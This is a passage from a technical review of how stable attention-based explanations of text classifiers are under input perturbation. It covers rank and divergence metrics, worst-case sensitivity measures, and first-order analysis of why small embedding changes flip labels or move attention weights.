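In the toy example, two tokens each move by one rank, so $\rho = 1 - 12/24 = 0.5$. One of the three token pairs reverses order, so $\tau = (2 - 1)/3 = 0.33$. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses Kendall's $\tau$ for individual explanations, because it responds more to local reversals, and Spearman's $\rho$ for overall trends.

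Rank correlations penalize a reversal between two negligible weights as much as one between two large weights. In a text of ten tokens, one might have a weight of 0.91 and the other nine weights from 0.0096 to 0.0104. If noise reversed the order of those nine, nobody could see the difference on a heat map, but $\tau$ would fall to −0.6. The table compares this case with the toy example.

| Measure | Range | "Dull" and "brilliant" trade places | Nine tiny weights reverse order |
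|---|---|---|---|
| JSD | 0 to 0.693 | 0.0012 | 0.00003 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Top-2 overlap | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pearson | −1 to 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Spearman | −1 to 1 | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| Kendall | −1 to 1 | 0.33 | −0.60 |

Jain and Wallace used Kendall's $\tau$ to compare attention weights with other importance scores, and conceded that irrelevant tokens may have added noise. They replied that gradients and the effect of leaving a word out agreed with each other much better than with attention, though the same noise should have lowered that correlation too. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) still describes Kendall's $\tau$ as often misleading because of the tail of the ranking, and reports Pearson's correlation and JSD instead. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) found lower values of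 $\tau$ in models whose attention weights were closer to uniform, where small differences decide the ranks.

One remedy is to compute the rank correlation over the top tokens only and report it next to a divergence, as *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) does with Spearman's $\rho$ and the KL divergence. This seems better than relying on a single measure. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) compared several similarity measures for ranked word lists and found that changing only the measure could lower the similarity by up to 65 percent.

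With BERT, a researcher also has to choose which attention distributions to compare. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* averages the divergence over heads and token positions. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023), which compares attention between language models, averages the weights over heads first and then computes the JSD. Averaging the weights first can hide changes. If two heads swap attention patterns, the averaged weights stay the same and the JSD is 0.

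### Average-case and worst-case measures

All these formulas compare one perturbed result with one original. A researcher who tries many perturbations has to combine the results, usually by taking the mean or the maximum. The mean describes the effect of ordinary noise, but it can hide a large deviation. If nine noise draws give a JSD of 0.001 and a tenth gives 0.3, the mean is only 0.031. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) recommends reporting the maximum too, because a single large deviation matters in high-stakes settings even when the average is acceptable.

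Two worst-case measures are standard for explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the local Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change near a given input. For attention weights it is

$$L(x) = \max_{0 < \lVert r \rVert \le \epsilon} \frac{\lVert \alpha(x + r) - \alpha(x) \rVert_2}{\lVert r \rVert_2}$$

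The attention weights in the toy example move by an L2 distance of 0.066. If a perturbation of length 0.055 causes this shift, the ratio is 1.2, so $L$ is at least 1.2. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add that no single value of $L$ is ideal, and they use the estimates only to compare explanation methods.

The maximum is hard to find because many explanation methods have no usable gradient. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new trial point from the results so far. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.1 and used 200 evaluations per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. Attention weights do have gradients with respect to the embeddings, so PGD works for them. For inputs where continuous changes make little sense, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola offer a weaker version of the measure that compares an example only with test-set examples within $\epsilon$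 of it.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, drop the division and call the result max-sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\lVert r \rVert \le \epsilon} \lVert \alpha(x + r) - \alpha(x) \rVert$$

Max-sensitivity can't exceed $\epsilon$ times the local Lipschitz constant. It was proposed as an alternative because the ratio that defines the Lipschitz constant can be unbounded. A gradient-based explanation may jump at a point, and dividing the jump by an ever smaller distance gives an ever larger number. Max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the explanation is bounded. For attention weights, its L2 version can't exceed $\sqrt{2}$, the distance between two distributions that each put all their weight on a different token.

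Using business data, *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) demonstrates another drawback of dividing by the input change. Volatile features of little importance can dominate the resulting Lipschitz ratio, and a score that gives more weight to highly ranked features rates the same explanations differently. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes variants that instead divide by the change in the model's internal representations or its logits. For attention, dividing by the change in the logits would show whether the heat map changed more than the prediction did.

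Many "worst-case" figures come from random sampling. *DocXEval* (2026) estimates max-sensitivity by adding uniform noise between $-r$ and $r$ to each input component and keeping the largest change. On a BERT embedding with 768 components, this noise typically has an L2 length of about $16r$, so "radius" can only mean the maximum norm. The largest change from a few random draws is a poor estimate of the true maximum, because random vectors rarely point in a damaging direction, as Gao and Oates's results with BERT suggest. The estimate also rises with the number of draws, so figures from 10 draws and 1,000 draws are not comparable.

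Average-case measures are easier to analyse. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) derives one for a single attention layer with random weights and many dimensions. The expected agreement between the clean and noisy outputs equals that of a plain linear layer multiplied by the probability that the attention pattern stays the same. Output stability therefore depends directly on attention stability, at least in this setting.

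Yeh and colleagues point out that an explanation that never changes gets a perfect score on all these measures. A classifier that gave every token the same weight would have a JSD of 0 under any perturbation that keeps the number of tokens the same, but its heat map would be useless. They therefore also report infidelity, the squared error from using the explanation to predict how the model's output responds to a larger change in the input. Averaging gradient explanations of handwritten digits over noisy copies of the image improved both measures, cutting max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84.

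*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) tests metrics such as max-sensitivity by damaging explanations with noise or shuffling and checking whether the intact version scores better. With max-sensitivity, it did 95.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. But the test doesn't include flattening an explanation towards a constant, a kind of damage that should improve its max-sensitivity score.

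### The stability and sensitivity tests of Yin and colleagues

In *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) proposed two tests of the faithfulness of explanations for text classifiers. They applied the tests to methods that give each token an importance score. They did not test attention weights, though the tests would work for them.

The stability test assumes that two inputs the model treats alike should get similar explanations. Yin and colleagues replace up to four tokens with synonyms. They work down from the most important token, each time choosing the synonym that changes the importance ranking most, and stop before the probability of the original label has moved by more than a threshold: 0.1 for BERT and 0.2 for a BiLSTM. The score is Spearman's $\rho$ between the rankings before and after, so a higher score means a more stable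 explanation. The threshold excludes cases where the explanation changed because the prediction did. But it limits only the change in probability, so a text like the toy example, whose probability moves by 0.094, would pass under the BERT threshold even though its label flips. Ivankay and colleagues instead require the label to stay the same and set no limit on the change in confidence.

The sensitivity test uses embedding perturbations. It takes the tokens that an explanation ranks highest, perturbs only their embeddings, and finds the smallest perturbation that flips the label:

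$$\epsilon_S = \min \lVert r \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{y}(x + r) \neq \hat{y}(x), \quad r_t = 0 \text{ for } t \notin S$$

Here $S$ is the set of top tokens, and the norm is the L2 length of all the perturbations joined into one vector. Yin and colleagues approximate $\epsilon_S$ using PGD with 100 steps and a binary search. They repeat this for the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent of tokens and summarise the results by the area under the curve, where a lower value is better.

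They also computed comprehensiveness, an older measure of how far the model's score falls when the top tokens are removed. Higher values are better. The data were 200 test texts from each of three sets: SST-2 film-review sentences, Yelp reviews, and AG News items labelled "world" or "business". The table gives the SST-2 results, averaged over three training runs. "Random" assigns importance at random.

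| Explanation method | BERT: compr. | BERT: sens. | BERT: stab. | BiLSTM: compr. | BiLSTM: sens. | BiLSTM: stab. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.853 | −0.343 | 0.162 | 5.394 | −0.316 |
| Gradient length | 0.371 | 0.546 | 0.850 | 0.196 | 3.448 | 0.860 |
| Gradient × embedding | 0.257 | 0.814 | 0.336 | 0.520 | 4.327 | 0.692 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.420 | 0.711 | 0.729 | 0.606 | 4.500 | 0.767 |
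| DeepLIFT | 0.266 | 0.820 | 0.351 | 0.538 | 4.404 | 0.669 |
| Occlusion | 0.498 | 0.655 | 0.604 | 0.595 | 4.436 | 0.756 |
| LIME | 0.562 | 0.626 | 0.458 | 0.609 | 4.367 | 0.563 |
| PGD × embedding | 0.390 | 0.560 | 0.605 | 0.548 | 4.228 | 0.713 |
| PGD length | 0.373 | 0.542 | 0.853 | 0.229 | 3.420 | 0.875 |
| Certification bound | – | – | – | 0.524 | 4.317 | 0.692 |

Occlusion blanks out one token at a time, and DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its value for a reference input. Yin and colleagues devised the last three methods. "PGD length" scores a token by how far PGD moves its embedding, and "PGD × embedding" multiplies that movement by the embedding. The certification method computes its scores from a provable bound on the output and doesn't scale to BERT.

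The criteria rank the methods very differently. On SST-2, LIME has the best comprehensiveness for both models, but its stability is only 0.458 for BERT, and on Yelp it drops to 0.002. Some of this instability may come from LIME's random sampling. For the BiLSTM on Yelp, Integrated Gradients has the best comprehensiveness at 0.780, compared with 0.166 for PGD length. PGD length does better than Integrated Gradients in the sensitivity test, where lower is better, with 8.943 compared with 12.394.

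Part of the disagreement comes from words that count against the predicted label. If a review is positive overall but contains "hate", removing "hate" leaves the label positive, so the word is unimportant by the comprehensiveness measure. Making the word slightly more negative could flip the label, so it is important by the sensitivity test. Someone choosing an explanation method has to decide which kind of importance they want to measure.

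PGD length ranks first or ties for first in sensitivity and stability on all three datasets and both models. Its sensitivity results are weak evidence because the method selects the tokens that PGD moves most, and the test then runs PGD on those tokens. Its high stability is more informative because the stability test uses synonym swaps, which played no part in the method's design. On BERT, however, plain gradient length scores 0.850 for stability, nearly as high as PGD length's 0.853.

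The "synonyms" are sometimes wrong. In a business story, one swap turned "general motors" into "comprehensive motors" and "billion" into "trillion", with no change in BERT's score. The DeepLIFT ranking changed considerably ($\rho$ = 0.317), but the swap had also changed what the text said. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a low stability score may be due to either the explanation method or the model. The model can reach the same probability through a different computation, in which case a faithful explanation should change.

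### Why a low sensitivity score is good for an explanation

A robust classifier needs a large perturbation before its label flips, while the sensitivity test gives an explanation a better score when a small perturbation to its "important" words flips the label. These criteria are compatible because the test holds the model fixed and varies only which words are perturbed. If perturbing the three "important" words flips the label at a length of 0.5, and perturbing three random words takes 0.9, the prediction depends more on the "important" words. For a robust classifier, both lengths would be high, but a good explanation would still yield a lower one than random words.

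The raw scores therefore can't be used to compare models. BERT's best score on SST-2 is 0.542 and the BiLSTM's is 3.420, but the models have different embeddings with different numbers of components. Dividing each score by the same model's score for random tokens gives 0.64 for BERT and 0.63 for the BiLSTM. The same problem arises when comparing classifiers trained in different ways, because training for robustness should raise the score for every set of tokens. Hu and colleagues nevertheless use the score for such a comparison and count lower scores as better.

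### A robustness score from 2026

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, show how an audit can reduce these choices to a single number. Their robustness score is one minus the mean JSD under Gaussian noise:

$$R(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{JSD}\left(\tilde{E}(x), \tilde{E}(x + \delta_i)\right), \qquad \delta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

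$\tilde{E}$ is the explanation, rescaled so that its importance scores sum to 1. Attention weights already sum to 1, so they would need no rescaling. Ralinirina and colleagues applied the formula to 30 test cases from tabular food-security data for Madagascar, with $\sigma = 0.1$ and 10 noise draws per case. SHAP, an explanation method based on Shapley values, scored 0.902 for a random forest and 0.978 for XGBoost, while LIME scored 0.700 and 0.658. For a neural network, SHAP did slightly worse than LIME, scoring 0.694 compared with 0.738.

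They say a score near 0 means that the explanation changes a lot, but they don't state the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, the score can't fall below 0.307. LIME's score of 0.658 corresponds to a mean JSD of 0.342, which is about half the maximum with natural logarithms and about a third with base 2.

A more serious problem is that the 0.978, the highest robustness in the study, comes partly from explanations that give no feature any importance, as expected from Yeh and colleagues' argument. For some cases that XGBoost predicted with near certainty, SHAP gave every feature an importance of zero, which left the JSD undefined. Ralinirina and colleagues fixed this by adding $10^{-10}$ to each component before rescaling, which turns an all-zero explanation into a uniform one. If the explanation is all zero both before and after the noise, the JSD is 0 and the case gets a perfect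 score.

The audit averages $R$ with a fidelity score to guard against explanations that are stable but wrong. The fidelity score is one minus the relative change in the prediction after the audit masks the top features, so it approaches 1 when masking barely changes the prediction. The accompanying text, however, describes a score near 1 as a noticeable shift. As written, the formula gives higher scores to explanations that highlight features the model hardly uses.

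In the toy example with a single perturbation, $R$ would be 0.9988, even though the darkest word in the attention heat map and the predicted label both changed. Someone auditing such heat maps would also need top-$k$ overlap and the flip rate.

### What a usable stability report states

To make the perturbation reproducible, a study should report its radius, the norm, the type of noise and the tokens it applies to. For a single BERT embedding, a radius of 0.1 allows an L2 length of at most 0.1 if the radius is measured in the L2 norm, but up to 2.8 if it is measured in the L∞ norm. In Hu and colleagues' comparison of training methods, where $\delta$ is 0.001, treating $\delta$ as a variance rather than a standard deviation makes the noise about 32 times as long. For Gaussian noise, the study should give the standard deviation and the number of draws, and for a worst-case search, the number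 of steps and their size. Adding noise to one token of a 20-token sentence is a much milder test than adding the same noise to all 20.

Stability scores also need a baseline. In Yin and colleagues' stability test, random explanations score about −0.3 rather than 0, because the search keeps the worst ranking it finds. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* compares the divergence between two language models' attention with the divergence in a reference pair, whose models have the same structure, size and training data but slightly different training. A stability study could do the same with two copies of a classifier trained from different random seeds. A JSD of 0.01 under noise would then count as small if the JSD between the two copies were larger.

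Finally, the spread across texts matters to anyone who sees one heat map at a time. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* reports mean correlations (± standard deviation) between attention and gradients of 0.71 ± 0.21 on short film-review sentences and 0.80 ± 0.07 on full reviews. The means are close, but the standard deviation is three times as large for the short sentences. A stability report should give the spread over texts, the spread over training runs, and the share of texts whose top word or label changes.

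## Why a small change can flip the predicted label

The toy classifier labels "dull but brilliant" positive with a logit of 0.19, so any perturbation that lowers the logit by more than 0.19 changes the label. An embedding has hundreds of components, and a perturbation can change all of them at once. If each of these changes lowers the logit slightly, the total drop can exceed 0.19 even though no component has moved far.

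### The gradient and the margin

Let $M(x)$ be the margin between the top two logits or, in a classifier with only one logit, that logit's distance from 0. Let $g$ be the margin's gradient with respect to the embeddings. For a small perturbation $r$,

$$M(x + r) \approx M(x) + g \cdot r$$

The label flips when the dot product is negative and larger in size than the margin:

$$-\,g \cdot r > M(x)$$

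For a perturbation of a given length, the dot product is most negative when $r$ points directly against $g$. It then equals $-\lVert g \rVert_2 \lVert r \rVert_2$, so the shortest perturbation that flips the label has a length of about

$$\epsilon^*(x) \approx \frac{M(x)}{\lVert g \rVert_2}$$

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) show in *Robustness of classifiers* that this formula is exact for a linear classifier. With more than two labels, they compute the distance to the decision boundary between the predicted label and each other label, and take the smallest. The label with the nearest boundary is not always the one with the second-highest logit, because the gap between the predicted label's logit and a lower one may close faster as the input changes.

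If the radius limits the largest component of the perturbation instead of its length, the worst step moves every component by the full radius in its harmful direction. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes this as the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one gradient calculation.

Suppose that "brilliant" has an embedding with 300 components, and that the logit changes by 0.1 per unit of each. Moving every component by 0.0067 in the harmful direction shifts the logit by

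$$300 \times 0.1 \times 0.0067 \approx 0.20$$

The logit falls from 0.19 to about −0.01 and the label becomes "negative". The whole perturbation has a length of only 0.12.

### Random noise mostly cancels out

Now suppose each component moves by the same 0.0067, but up or down at random. Some of the changes raise the logit and others lower it, so the typical shift is only

$$\sqrt{300} \times 0.1 \times 0.0067 \approx 0.012$$

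The typical shift is smaller than the worst-case shift by a factor of $\sqrt{300}$, or about 17. Flipping the label would take a shift 16 times as large as the typical one, which in practice never happens. If the noise were 17 times as long, with a length of about 2, roughly one draw in six would flip the label.

Fawzi and colleagues prove that the factor of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of components, also holds approximately for nonlinear classifiers if the decision boundary (the surface where the label changes) is flat enough. They also show that an adversary who can choose the worst perturbation within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions needs one about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the worst case over all directions. For a BERT embedding with 768 components, random noise has to be about 28 times as long as that worst case to change the label, while an adversary who can combine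 eight random directions needs a perturbation about 10 times as long.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four combinations of image network and dataset, with 1,000 images for each. The average length of the change needed to flip the label was within 10 percent of the prediction, even when the adversary could use only a hundredth of the dimensions. The results show that the approximation can work for deep networks, but they don't measure how well it works for text because the networks were all image classifiers.

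Because random noise mostly cancels out, average-case and worst-case stability scores for the same classifier can differ by a factor of 10 or more.

### Perturbing every token at once

If all 20 tokens of a sentence have gradients like the one above, moving every component by 0.0067 shifts the logit by 4.0, enough to overturn a prediction made with 98 percent probability. Random noise of the same size shifts it by about 0.05. The worst-case shift grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the shift from random noise grows only with the square root of that number.

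Limiting the perturbation's total length reduces the difference between perturbing all 20 tokens and perturbing one. A perturbation of length 0.12 shifts the logit by 0.9 when spread over the 20 tokens and by 0.2 when applied to one.

These figures assume that each token's gradient is as steep in a long text as in a short one, which is often false. In a classifier with one attention layer, the attention weights sum to 1, so if they stay fixed, adding the same vector to every hidden state shifts the logit by the same amount whether the text has 3 tokens or 300. (The perturbation can also flip the label by moving the weights.)

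Gao and Oates tested the most restricted version of this attack, in which one vector has to work for every token of every text. They searched for the vector on training texts, then added it to texts not used in the search. They fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 and three other tasks. In QNLI the classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question, in MRPC whether two sentences are paraphrases, and in CoLA whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. CoLA is scored by a correlation, where 0 is chance.

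| Task | No perturbation | Length 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Random vector, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.929 | 0.892 | 0.823 | 0.704 | 0.585 | 0.931 |
| QNLI | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.897 | 0.844 | 0.499 | 0.915 |
| MRPC | 0.882 | 0.860 | 0.811 | 0.770 | 0.748 | 0.884 |
| CoLA | 0.585 | 0.580 | 0.566 | 0.278 | 0.168 | 0.578 |

The first-order argument predicts the random vectors' failure, because in 768 dimensions a random vector of length 0.20 typically has a component of only 0.007 along any given direction, including the most harmful one. The sharp drop on QNLI between 0.15 and 0.20 also fits the argument if many texts have similar margins, because the shift would then exceed most of those margins at about the same perturbation length.

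One vector works for so many texts, which suggests that their gradients point in similar directions. It may also mean that the vector pushes every text towards the same label. SST-2 and QNLI have roughly equal numbers of texts with each label, so a classifier that always predicted the same label would score about 0.5, close to the results at length 0.20. Gao and Oates don't break down the errors by label, so their results can't confirm this. If this explanation is right, the vector flips nearly all the texts with one label and few of the others, and an attacker who could choose a vector for each text would cause more errors.

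The search also missed more harmful perturbations, so the table understates how vulnerable these classifiers are. Gao and Oates tried giving each vocabulary item its own vector. This includes the single shared vector as a special case, so the most harmful set of vectors must do at least as much damage as the most harmful shared vector, yet the search left QNLI accuracy at 0.908. In a separate test on SST-2 with a different optimiser, a shared vector of length 0.15 cut accuracy to between 0.59 and 0.66, compared with 0.704 in the table. A tenth of the training data was enough to find such a vector.

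Gao and Oates turned the perturbation into text by replacing one word with the vocabulary item nearest to its perturbed embedding. On CoLA, changing the full stop after "terry delighted" to a semicolon flipped the predicted label from "unacceptable" to "acceptable". In another example, "the bears sniffed" became "a bears sniffed", which is ungrammatical, so the label change was correct.

A chosen direction also does more damage than a random one when the edits are real tokens. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) picked random positions in Wikipedia passages and used gradients to shortlist 50 replacement tokens for each. They kept the replacement that most raised the model's loss and compared it with a random token at the same position. The chosen tokens did more damage in all six models (four versions of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5). The models were predicting text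 rather than classifying it, but the method relies on the same first-order estimate.

### Where the straight-line estimate fails

The estimate $M(x) + g \cdot r$ treats the margin as if it changed along a straight line. In a neural network, the gradient itself changes as the embeddings move. If it changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, the error is at most

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \lVert r \rVert_2^2$$

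With $\beta = 5$ and the example's perturbation of length 0.12, the estimated shift is 0.20 and the error is at most 0.03. For a perturbation ten times as long, the estimated shift is 2.0 but the error may be as large as 3.4. The first-order argument therefore explains flips very near the original text much better than flips at the distance of a synonym.

*FireBERT* (2020) offers some evidence that the boundary is irregular at longer distances. It describes the Gaussian neighbourhoods of BERT's word vectors, at a standard deviation of 0.25, as full of scattered points where the label changes. If that standard deviation applies to each of the 768 components, the noise has a length of about 7, several times that of a typical BERT embedding. The scatter is only weak evidence of curvature, because points on either side of a flat boundary in 768 dimensions can look scattered in a two-dimensional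 plot.

Saturation can make the first-order estimate far too small. Many networks use the function $\tanh$, which is nearly flat for large inputs. Its slope at an input of 3 is 0.01, so if the input falls from 3 to 1, the estimated fall in the output is 0.02, but the actual fall is 0.23. A small gradient therefore doesn't guarantee that a label is stable. Xu and colleagues list hiding gradients as a type of defence because it hinders attacks that depend on them, but the harmful perturbation may still exist.

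Depth can make the gradient large because a perturbation passes through a series of steps, each of which can stretch it. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the standard bound that a chain of functions can stretch a perturbation by at most the product of each function's maximum stretch. Twelve layers that each stretch by up to 1.5 could enlarge a perturbation 130 times. In a recurrent network, a factor of 1.02 per word becomes a factor of 114 over a 239-word review, while a factor of 0.98 shrinks the perturbation to less than 1 percent of its original size. The gradient at the original text already includes this amplification, but the errors of the straight-line estimate also grow as they pass through later layers.

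A transformer's sensitivity to input changes may have no finite bound that holds for every input. Luo and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Kim and colleagues that ordinary dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant. A useful bound therefore has to be local, covering only a region around a particular text.

The product also often overestimates the total amplification, because the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer hardly stretches. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) measured this in two small Pythia language models at different stages of training. Training made individual layers more sensitive but their stretching directions less aligned, so the whole network amplified perturbations only moderately. The measurements used short texts and a small set of prompts.

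Some layers seem to correct perturbations. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) perturbed a language model's internal state at various depths. After a perturbation at layers 7, 15 or 23, the state tended to return towards its usual path. After one at layer 0, it often ended up far away, and a perturbation at layer 31, the second to last, had an even stronger effect. Embedding perturbations enter at the start of the network, where this study found little recovery.

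When a perturbation is extremely small, rounding affects its growth more than its direction does. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) found that perturbations of size 0.1 grew most along the directions the gradients predicted, but perturbations of size $10^{-10}$ grew about equally in all directions. Stability studies use perturbations much closer to 0.1, so the first-order argument is relevant to them.

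### Confidence is not distance

A user might expect a prediction made with 98 percent probability to be safe from small perturbations. But the probability depends only on the logits, while the distance to the decision boundary also depends on how steeply they change:

| Text | Logit | Probability | Gradient length | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 0.98 | 40 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.5 |

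The classifier is far more confident about text A, but a perturbation a fifth as long is enough to flip its label.

Confidence can also change without moving the boundary. Multiplying the toy classifier's output layer by 10 raises its logit from 0.19 to 1.9 and its probability from 0.55 to 0.87. The gradient also becomes 10 times as large, so the same perturbations flip the label. Ordinary training encourages this scaling because larger logits reduce the loss on texts that the classifier already labels correctly.

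When a prediction is very confident, its logit can move towards the boundary with little change in the probability. The logistic function's slope is never more than 1/4, and it is much lower at probabilities near 0 and 1. A fall of 0.2 in the logit reduces a probability of 0.547 to about 0.50, but reduces 0.999 only to 0.9988. TVD would be almost zero in the second case.

A certified radius takes both the margin and the steepness into account. Luo and colleagues give it as

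$$\frac{M(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,K}$$

where $K$ is the most that the vector of logits can change per unit of perturbation length. With a margin of 4, the radius is 0.14 if $K = 20$ but only 0.014 if $K = 200$, although the probabilities are identical.

*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) examined how well the logit margin tracks an input's distance to the decision boundary in image classifiers trained for robustness. The two agreed closely in some models, but in others the logit margin was a poor substitute, with large differences between classes. So confidence can be informative, but only after someone has checked it against measured distances for that model.

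Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, adapt the idea of distance to changes that preserve meaning. They use a second embedding model to judge how far a paraphrase has moved from the original meaning, and set a limit $\eta$ on that movement. They then calculate how far the classifier's own representation of the text can move towards the boundary for each unit of movement in the second model. If that rate is $s$, the first-order condition for a flip is

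$$\eta > \frac{M(x)}{s}$$

where $M(x)$ is now the distance from the representation to the boundary. A text is vulnerable if the classifier reacts strongly to changes that the second model considers minor. This avoids treating every direction in embedding space as equally meaningful, but the result depends on how well the second model judges meaning.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report that a toxicity classifier made confident errors when its input embeddings were perturbed. They embedded 10,000 online comments with two Qwen language models, rescaled each embedding to length 1, and trained a logistic regression on them. Without noise, the classifier had an AUC (the chance that a toxic comment gets a higher score than a harmless one) of 0.85 to 0.90. When they added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.028 to the single vector for each comment,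 not to its word embeddings, AUC fell to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72 percent of the errors had a confidence above 0.8.

In Sahoo and colleagues' work, noise of 0.02 means a standard deviation of 0.02 for each component of the embedding. Over 896 components, the noise has a length of 0.60, so it turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. At 0.028, the turn is about 40 degrees. Sahoo and colleagues understate the effect when they describe noise of 0.02 as 2 percent of the embedding's length, or a turn of about 1 degree.

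They also report that AUC again fell to about 0.5 when they added the same vector to every embedding, which is hard to explain. In a linear classifier, this shifts every score by the same amount, so the ranking of the comments, and therefore the AUC, should hardly change, since rescaling to length 1 has only a small effect. Something else in the experiment may have contributed to the collapse. The study illustrates that confidence can stay high while accuracy disappears, but it is not useful as evidence that a 2 percent change is enough to cause this.

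### Attacked texts are less stable than ordinary ones

An attack program usually stops as soon as the label flips, which should leave the altered text just across the boundary. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, detect such texts by their instability. Their method ranks the words of a text by importance, masks the top 20 one at a time, and measures how far each mask moves the text's representation. The representation is the average of the model's final hidden states, and the distance is one minus the cosine similarity. A small BiLSTM then uses the distances and the importance scores to decide whether the text has been altered.

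Tuck and Verma tested RoBERTa and DeBERTa classifiers on film reviews, business reviews and news, using two attack programs that replace words and one, DeepWordBug, that alters characters. The first results column below shows how far masking moved attacked texts relative to ordinary ones. The second shows the detector's accuracy averaged over the 18 combinations of dataset, model and attack, where guessing would score 50 percent.

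| How the words were ranked | Movement, attacked ÷ ordinary | Mean detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 1.93 | 88.5% |
| Attention × gradient | 1.84 | 84.6% |
| Attention, combined over layers | 1.91 | 79.1% |
| Random | 1.88 | 77.5% |

The internal representations of attacked texts moved nearly twice as far as those of unattacked texts, whichever words the method masked, so the instability seems to affect the whole text and not just the altered words. Tuck and Verma did not directly measure the distance to the decision boundary.

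Ranking by gradient gave better detection than ranking by attention in 17 of the 18 combinations, and ranking by attention beat random ranking by only 1.6 points on average. Tuck and Verma attribute the gradient's advantage to its ability to find the altered words. When an attack changed six words or fewer, the gradient ranking placed more than 80 percent of them in its top 20. For the two word-replacement attacks, rankings that found more of the altered words also tended to have higher detection accuracy (correlations of 0.66 and 0.52), but this relationship did not hold for DeepWordBug (−0.10).

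The gradient scores may also help the detector because large scores can indicate that a text is close to the boundary, regardless of which words rank highest. Tuck and Verma take the gradient of the loss for the predicted label. With two labels, this equals the logit's gradient multiplied by one minus the predicted probability, a factor of 0.45 for a prediction at 0.55 and 0.001 for one at 0.999. Attention weights don't contain this factor, and the random ranking gives every selected word the same score. A test that gave the detector only the masking distances would show how much of the gradient's advantage comes from choosing better words.

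## Why a small change can move the attention weights, with or without the label

The classifier computes its attention scores and its logit from the same embeddings, so a perturbation that moves the logit usually moves the attention weights too. How far the weights move depends largely on how close the scores were before the perturbation. Whether the new weights change the label depends on how much the tokens' contributions to the logit differ.

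### How the softmax responds to a change in the scores

The logarithm of an attention weight is the token's score minus a term that all the tokens share:

$$\ln \alpha_i = s_i - \ln \sum_j e^{s_j}$$

If the scores change by small amounts $\Delta s_j$, the shared term changes by their weighted mean. A small change in $\ln \alpha_i$ is a proportional change in $\alpha_i$, so

$$\Delta\alpha_i \approx \alpha_i\left(\Delta s_i - \sum_j \alpha_j\,\Delta s_j\right)$$

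A token gains weight only if its score rises by more than the weighted mean.

Suppose a perturbation raises the score of "dull" in "dull but brilliant" from 2.0 to 2.2 and leaves the other two scores alone. The weighted mean change is 0.446 × 0.2, or 0.089. The weight of "dull" rises by about 0.446 × (0.2 − 0.089), or 0.049, and the weight of "brilliant" falls by about 0.493 × 0.089, or 0.044. These estimates are accurate to within 0.001. The exact new weights are 0.496 for "dull", 0.055 for "but" and 0.449 for "brilliant", so "dull" is now the darkest word on the heat map.

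When only one token's score changes, its attention weight $\alpha$ changes by about $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ times the change in score. A rise of 0.2 in the score raises a weight of 0.5 by about 0.05, but a weight of 0.98 by only about 0.004.

If several scores change at once, the weights can move further. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, prove that for small changes the L2 shift in the weights is at most

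$$\alpha_{(1)}\left(1 - \alpha_{(1)} + \alpha_{(2)}\right)$$

times the L2 change in the scores, where $\alpha_{(1)}$ and $\alpha_{(2)}$ are the two largest weights.

| Attention weights | Largest shift per unit change in the scores |
|---|---|
| Two tokens with 0.5 each | 0.50 |
| "Dull but brilliant": 0.446, 0.060, 0.493 | 0.47 |
| 20 tokens with 0.05 each | 0.05 |
| One dominant token: 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.03 |

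The factor never exceeds 1/2. Luo and colleagues also arrive at 1/2, and note that earlier work gave the softmax a constant of 1.

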